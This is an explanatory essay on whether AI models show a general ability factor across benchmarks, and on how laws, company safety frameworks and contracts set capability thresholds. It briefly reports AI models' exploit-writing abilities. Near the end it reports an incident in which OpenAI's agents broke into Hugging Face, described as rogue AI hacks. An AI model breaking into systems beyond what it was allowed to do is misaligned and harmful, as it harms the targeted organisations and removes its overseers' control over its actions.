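If five tests are uncorrelated, a single factor explains 20% of the variance in their scores, the same share as one test contributes. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the factor explains 60%, and at a correlation of 0.875 it explains 90%. In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

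### A summary or a cause

A large first component means that scores rise together, but it does not explain why. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two things that people call g, the statistical pattern and a single mental capacity that produces it, such as Spearman's "mental energy" or the brain's processing speed. The pattern can exist without the capacity, just as a consumer price index rises when most prices rise but does not cause those increases.

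Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, argued in 1916 that test scores could correlate because the tests draw on overlapping abilities. If a mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their correlation will be about 0.5. That is close to the correlation found in humans, although this mind has no general ability. Other psychologists think scores correlate because abilities help each other develop, as good reading helps someone learn history.

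A general factor is still a useful summary of test scores. A person's g predicts education, job performance and health fairly well, and the general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. A general factor in machines might be as useful while, like g, revealing nothing about what goes on inside them. Even the parts of Muehlhauser's Kludge AI might improve together if its owners bought more hardware.

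### 591 language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a general factor in test results they downloaded from Hugging Face in March 2024. They began with 3,862 models and removed those too similar to others, because near copies get similar scores and could inflate the correlations. This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

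Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, well above the figure for humans.

Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. None of them measured spatial ability, memory or speed, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated almost perfectly, at 0.98 to 0.99. But verbal tests in people correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so similar content may not be the whole explanation. Models also don't get tired, so researchers can ask them hundreds of questions and measure each ability very precisely. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

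The researchers had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, as in people, but that structure did not fit the data, and they tried several others before settling on their final version. This choice affects the exact figure of 66% but not the positive correlations.

Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters.

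Ilić and Gignac did not decide whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, and their 2024 paper uses the neutral term "artificial general ability". A student who has studied many subjects thoroughly has high achievement but might struggle with something new. In an earlier paper, Gignac and E. T. Szodorai had argued that language models may show achievement rather than intelligence, given how developers build and train them. Krakauer mistakenly describes the 2024 paper as reaching this conclusion. Ilić and Gignac's caution is sensible, because high scores on existing tests cannot show how well a model would learn something unlike its training data.

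Gignac and Szodorai also proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the pattern of positive correlations among test scores, whatever the systems' level of ability. This differs from every definition that AI companies use. A correlation describes differences between many systems, so a single model cannot have general intelligence in this sense, and a group of very weak models could show a general factor as clearly as a group of very capable ones.

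### A rise and a possible fall

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor changes as models improve. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the leading models of late 2025. Most of the possible scores were missing, since developers rarely run old tests on new models. He had complete results for 19 models on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and PhD-level science.

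The five components accounted for 90.0%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6% of the variance. These shares can be converted into an effective number of dimensions:

1 ÷ (0.900² + 0.066² + 0.019² + 0.009² + 0.006²) = 1 ÷ 0.815 = 1.23

If all five components had been the same size, the result would have been 5. The models therefore differed almost entirely along a single dimension.

Time inflates this result. Among children aged four to 14, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing only how far each model lay above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations remained positive. The correction may remove too much, because if one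 underlying improvement raised all the scores from year to year, removing the trend also removes part of the general factor.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods. The last begins with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The first component's share of the variance was:

| Period | Four tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | too little data |
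| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | too little data |

In his account, the factor was strongest while all the companies were building larger models in much the same way, and it weakened as the companies began to specialise. The fall from 92% to 64% is the most striking result but also the least reliable. Krakauer checked the earlier periods by randomly shuffling the scores on each test, which removes any real connection between tests. With seven models and four tests, one shuffle in 20 still produced a first component of about 64% or more. With four models, chance could produce a figure that high even more easily. Krakauer acknowledges he cannot confirm a second factor in the last period.

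The tests had also become too easy. Once every model scores between 90% and 95%, the differences are mostly noise, and correlations can fall even if the models' abilities are as closely connected as before. The fall from 92% to 77% on five tests is better evidence of specialisation, though it still comes from just seven models in each period.

Krakauer also looked at what remained after he removed the first component. Scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science were still correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and programming (0.53). Most other correlations became negative, and he concluded that models trade one kind of ability for another.

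Those negative correlations are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they seem. The five tests had almost equal weights in the first component, so after it is removed, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above expectation on one test therefore has to be below it on others. The average correlation should be about −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The two pairs of tests that stayed positively correlated are more informative.

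### General capability and "Claudiness"

The general factor is weaker when the tests are more varied. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies principal component analysis to benchmarks of tasks that include using a computer, understanding videos and running a factory in a video game. The first component captured about half the variance in scores, and every benchmark with a large weight in that component had a positive weight.

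The second component was much smaller and only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague who saw the list recognised the pattern as Anthropic's Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

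The rapid success of early language models at many language tasks fits the deep explanation. The second component slightly supports the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every ability improved without targeted training. An unusual test that no developer had prepared for could help decide between the explanations, but outsiders do not know what the models were trained on.

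### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses the general dimension to rank models. Its Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, differs from the psychometric AGI score, where experts chose ten abilities and gave them equal weight. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models' results. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

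C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and α is 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 174 should score 92%. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the available results together. Because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, Epoch can extend the scale after the old ones become too easy.

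The numbers have no meaning by themselves, because Epoch set the scale for convenience, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra.

When Epoch AI introduced the index, it found that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a model scoring 174 would have a horizon of more than 60 hours, about 28 times GPT-5's. METR's November figure for the best public models was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is a good reason not to treat the old conversion as fixed.

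Choosing different tests can also change the ranking. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 points on the company's own composite, the Intelligence Index, five fewer than Fable 5.1. Epoch's 99% figure accounts only for uncertainty about capability as measured by its own benchmarks, not for differences between those benchmarks and another company's. Two indexes may closely agree on how models released several years apart compare, but disagree about which of this year's models is best.

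### A strong factor with jagged models

A general factor may seem to contradict the evidence that models are jagged. An invented example shows how both can be true:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 75% | 55% | 25% |
| Model C | 90% | 70% | 40% |

Each model scores 15 points higher than the previous one on every test, so the correlation between any two tests is exactly 1 and the first component accounts for all the variance. Yet each model scores 50 points higher on vocabulary than on mazes. If people average 65% on all three tests, Model C is far better than people at vocabulary and far worse at mazes.

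The contradiction disappears because principal component analysis begins by subtracting each test's average. Model B is average on every test, so its three scores become 0, while Model A's become −1 and Model C's become +1. This removes the large difference between vocabulary and mazes that all the models share, so they look perfectly smooth. The general factor describes how models differ from each other, so it doesn't measure jaggedness in the usual sense, which is about how models differ from people.

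For these models, anyone with the table could predict the rest of a model's scores from just one. If a new model scored 80% on vocabulary, they could predict that it would score 60% on arithmetic and 30% on mazes. The maze prediction would be too low if the developer had found a better way to train the model on mazes.

Real models follow the common pattern less exactly. Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses to show a persistent difference between Claude models and others. In September, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these scores:

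| | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra was ahead in general but behind in software engineering. Its own scores lie within six points of each other, but that doesn't necessarily mean its abilities are fairly even, because Epoch AI measures difficulty by how hard a task is for AI models, not for people. A task that any child could do but every model fails would hardly affect the differences between these scores.

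A high general score does not guarantee that a model can do ordinary work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Predicting a dangerous ability

People worried about AI risk usually want to know about specific abilities, such as hacking or designing a virus. A general score is a sensible early warning, because a model that is better at most things is probably better at these too. AI companies already use such scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, which covers about 300 models. Anthropic divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate, and a result above 1 suggests that progress has sped up. OpenAI includes its own version of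 the index in its safety report on GPT-6.2, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

How accurately a general score warns of a particular ability depends on the ability. Epoch AI found that the correlation between its index and individual benchmarks had a median of 0.90 but ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. With a correlation of r, the typical error in predicting a benchmark score from the index is √(1 − r²) of what it would be without the index. That is 44% at a correlation of 0.90, a large improvement, but 89% at 0.46, which is little better than a guess. These percentages are approximate because Epoch compared rankings rather than scores. They probably also overstate how well the index predicts, because each benchmark is part of the index.

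Long time spans also raise the correlations. Epoch's data on METR's time horizon cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. A government deciding about a new model needs to distinguish it from others released within the past few months, and the correlations among those models may be much lower.

The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a change in hacking ability that did not affect other work would barely move the general score. Epoch therefore added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate cyber index.

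A general score could not have shown Anthropic that the problem with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in 2026, was its ability to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, describe this ability as a step-change over earlier leading models. The model could find complex flaws, write exploits for them and combine these into a complete attack, which was one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release it to everyone. Ho (2026) examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and also considered the model a major advance in hacking. This does not refute the general factor, since Mythos may have improved at most other things too.

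A model can also be dangerous without being near the top of any ranking. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that it trails the best closed models at hacking by six to seven months. Yet Bogaart and colleagues report that in offline tests it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The same method failed against Chrome. The harm such a model could do depends partly on how quickly software companies deliver their fixes, which no test of the model can measure.

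Whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right affects whether developers can keep dangerous skills out of a model. If abilities are largely separate, a company might leave hacking or virology out of a model's training and keep most of its other skills, as Carlsmith hoped. If one ability produces them all, the dangerous skills could appear anyway as the model improved at harmless work. Bostrom expected something similar, arguing that a machine with any one superpower would need roughly human-level general intelligence. The evidence from Claude's uneven strengths favours separate abilities, but much too weakly for a company to rely on it.

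A general factor found in language models also provides little information about other kinds of AI. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. The drug-discovery program that proposed toxic molecules would get no score, because Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks and the program could not answer their questions.

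## How laws and company policies draw the line

Lawmakers and AI companies cannot wait for researchers to agree on how to measure generality before deciding which systems need extra precautions, so they need a test that works on real products. Since 2021 they have tried tests based on a system's purpose, the amount of computation used to train it, and whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Some campaigners have instead relied on a single threshold, AGI or superintelligence, as did the parties to one very large contract for almost seven years.

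### The European Union's general-purpose category

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider had in mind. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and labelled others high-risk, including screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people could oversee the systems. Providers of most other AI systems would have few or no new duties.

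Sorting by purpose suits narrow AI, because a program for ranking job applicants does nothing else. A language model has no particular purpose until someone types a request. Under the 2021 draft, a company selling access to such a model could have said that it intended no high-risk use. The duties would then have fallen on any small firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool, even though that firm could not inspect the training data or retrain the model.

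National governments added "general purpose AI systems" to their version of the law in 2022, and the European Parliament added foundation models in 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models until late in the negotiations. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, still sorts systems by purpose but adds separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider sells them. So the rules for a car dealer's chatbot depend on its purpose, while the rules for the model underneath depend on how general it is.

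The definition does not give a number of tasks. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a rough test: a model should normally count if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the usual estimate for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

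For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23, so the model would just qualify. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took more computation than GPT-3's. The guidelines therefore keep a version of the old distinction, with no category between narrow and general.

Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, inform the companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception.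 The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results or number of users. Providers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months but left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

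It is often unclear where an AI model ends and an AI system begins, which affects both sets of rules. The Act, for example, gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, and some documents define general-purpose models without first defining a model. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus everything around it, including the interface.

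That rule is clear, but abilities are harder to separate. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the software around the model. A regulator who tested only the model, as Sun and colleagues define it, could miss much of what customers can do with it.

### Counting operations

California set its line ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and covers broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, this total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run.

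If the developer of such a model also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a transparency report for each model it releases and a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law requires developers to explain how they deal with these risks but doesn't prescribe how safe a model must be.

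Lawmakers prefer to count operations because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and because models trained with more computation have usually been more capable. But the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as methods improve. Suppose it falls each year to a third of the previous year's amount. An ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations one year would take about 7 × 10^25 the next. A new model with that ability would then be below California's line but just as dangerous.

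Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage. Those models are therefore below the threshold even by California's broad method of counting, so SB 53 does not require a transparency report for them.

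Kaplan's claim is about most of the models, and another commenter on the same post thought the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, had probably taken more computation to train. If so, Anthropic might still be a frontier developer under SB 53 and have to publish a framework. The EU's threshold is lower and may cover many of the models that California's misses. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would be at a fifth of California's threshold but twice the EU's.

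A lower threshold covers more companies. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the cutoff was about 100 times below the level of the leading models and could burden smaller developers. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest that the gap is much smaller for most of Anthropic's models. Sacks could still be right about costs, because the cost to a small company depends on what the law requires, not on how much computation its competitors use.

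The consequences are more serious for international agreements. The LessWrong post discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Researchers could then safely publish better training methods, because nobody outside the monitored clusters could make full use of them. If a leading model needs less than 10^26 operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model, if they are not already.

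### Measuring the model or limiting the company

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They could not avoid this limit by training more efficiently, because it applies to the loss a model reaches, not the computation used to reach it.

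The proposal covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

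Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which contains Zs, so its measured loss would make it look less capable than it is. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing and could be part of a larger agreement.

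Another approach is to limit all the computation a company uses for research instead of counting operations for each model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

In Tadepalli's equation, if AI doubles a company's effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its research computation, progress doubles. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more computers for them, and that AI's share falls to less than half once this is taken into account. If he is right, limits on research computation would slow progress considerably, even though the amount of computation used to make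 any one model is a poor guide to its abilities. The equation's exponents are assumptions, but he says his main result does not depend on this particular equation.

### Company thresholds for separate dangers

Companies can also test directly for the abilities they are worried about. In its technical report on how developers assess their most advanced models, the industry group Frontier Model Forum explains that some developers decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. They publish these capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which differ from company to company:

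| Framework | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level (April 2025) | gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on fairly well-defended targets | helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
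| Anthropic (February 2026) | significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons | no formal threshold | automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top research teams |

None of these thresholds requires a model to be general. A specialised program for designing viruses could cross the biology threshold without being able to hold a conversation. The thresholds for AI research come closest to the older argument about AGI, because they reflect Good's concern that machines might design better machines. OpenAI also has a "Critical" level for each danger, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

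Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a threshold works. Its policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Testing this directly would be criminal and dangerous, so developers use substitutes. In one test described by the Frontier Model Forum, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, and testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

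Anthropic used a written version, in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon and experts graded the plans. People who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Carrying out even a good plan might require laboratory skills that no model can supply. But Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution.

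Those protections included classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also made its model harder to steal, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that stored it. Both measures address that specific danger. The classifiers don't affect most users, whereas a rule triggered by AGI would have to apply to the whole model.

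### Who decides when a model has crossed a threshold

The same case shows how much depends on the judgement of the company, which chooses the test, marks the results and decides what they mean. This has become particularly difficult for AI research, because many of the tests are now too easy for the models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the safety level that Anthropic gave that model in early 2026, but wrote that Anthropic's process for assigning levels was "breaking down" and might not get the right answer for the next major version.

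Newer tests give finer-grained results but still require judgement. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a test of how well models can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. Neither score shows whether a model can automate a research team, so someone at Anthropic still has to choose the score that should trigger more protection.

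Outside reviewers can help. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review of an earlier risk report and answered more than two dozen questions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR could see more than the public, but it still depended on Anthropic for the evidence.

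A company can also change its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. Its new policy separates what Anthropic intends to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument may be correct, but a promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it when competition makes it hard to keep.

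Thresholds can miss dangers too. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so it did not require the company to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. People at the company noticed the danger and held the model back anyway. Another company, or Anthropic under more pressure, might have released it, as the written policy allowed.

### Banning general systems and keeping tools

Some campaigners think these piecemeal measures are inadequate and want governments to ban the most general systems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed such a ban in detail in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Under his proposal, AlphaFold would remain legal because it is very good at predicting protein structures but does nothing else. A self-driving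 car would also remain legal because, although it acts by itself, it only drives.

In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, part of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre presents a table of AI categories from narrow programs to superintelligence and describes them as points on continuous spectra. He reserves "full" AGI for systems that can do essentially everything people can, at or above the level of top experts. He also wants to keep "tool AI", which can include general-purpose models of roughly human ability as long as people have guaranteed control over them. His proposal is therefore more precise than a ban on all AI that isn't narrow, and it revives the idea of a capable tool that Karnofsky defended in 2012.

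Autonomy is the hardest of these properties to regulate. A developer who adds software and permissions can turn a model that gives advice into one that acts, perhaps in an afternoon. Aguirre therefore also proposes caps on computation, at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. Officials could enforce these caps, but Kaplan's figures suggest that the training cap is now too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of it.

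The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement contrasts useful "AI tools" with superintelligence, which it describes as able to significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This wording does not affect current products, but it would also allow a system that was superhuman at hacking and AI research and mediocre at everything else.

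Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that uses a much lower standard. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

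The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

The word "match" makes the first definition very broad. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the definition as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, which sounds more like the usual meaning of superintelligence. Chen and colleagues had argued months earlier that the best models already matched people across most cognitive tasks. If a court accepted their argument, those models would be illegal, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction.

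The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The objection is strong against the first definition. Supporters could answer that they want to stop development at about its present level, but a bill with that purpose should say so instead of calling that level superintelligence.

The second definition is closer to Carlsmith's approach because it is based on a system's power rather than the number of tasks it can do. Its weakness is that nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Prosecutors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the system's skill at hacking and persuasion, and would face the same difficulties the companies have with their own thresholds.

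Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The longest practical test of a line drawn at AGI was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's commercial rights would end at AGI. Willison (2026) traces the wording through its later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

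At first, OpenAI's charter contained the only published definition of AGI, which was based on economically valuable work. It was unclear how anyone would establish that OpenAI had met it. According to documents reported on by the news site The Information in December 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

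Profit is much easier to measure than generality, but the two have little to do with each other. A company might earn $100 billion from one popular narrow product, or lose money on a fully general system that was expensive to run. Defining general AI by profit does make sense as a way to protect investors, who would have received their maximum return before losing anything.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft gave the decision to an independent panel of experts, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The panel would have had to settle a question on which experts publicly disagreed, and a great deal of money would have depended on its answer.

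On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone.

Two companies with good lawyers and full access to the technology had tried to draw the line with a definition, a sum of money and a panel, and then chose to rely on dates instead. Just over four months later, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. His remark might have started an expensive legal dispute under the old contract, but it didn't change what either company owed the other under the new one.

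### Lines that officials can check

The best argument for a bright line is that everyone knows in advance who has to obey it. California's lawmakers wanted this advantage when they told the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the criteria the department should consider include whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

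Counting operations does well on all three criteria. Capability thresholds do badly on the first, since nobody can test a model before it exists. A line at AGI or superintelligence does badly on all three, although it sounds the clearest. A ban on general systems would therefore be as simple to enforce as its supporters want only if it used a substitute for that line, such as a cap on computation.

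A legal threshold can be enforceable and still exclude serious incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's category for loss of control of a model applies only if somebody dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have kept his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

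The definition of a frontier model can also become outdated. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited approach but warns that its value depends on whether California keeps the definition current. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure, according to a state register, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. California's choice will also matter in other states. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and they treat which companies to cover as an open question.

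Lawmakers can use both operations and abilities to draw the line. They can set a low computation threshold to decide which developers must run tests, then use the results to decide which safeguards each model needs. The EU's rules already work partly this way. This would also address some of Sacks's concern, because a small company whose model showed no dangerous abilities would have to pay for the tests but not the safeguards. It works only if someone other than the developer can check the tests, and if the threshold falls as training becomes more efficient. Even then, it would miss a specialised program that took little computation to train, like the one that proposed toxic molecules in 2022.
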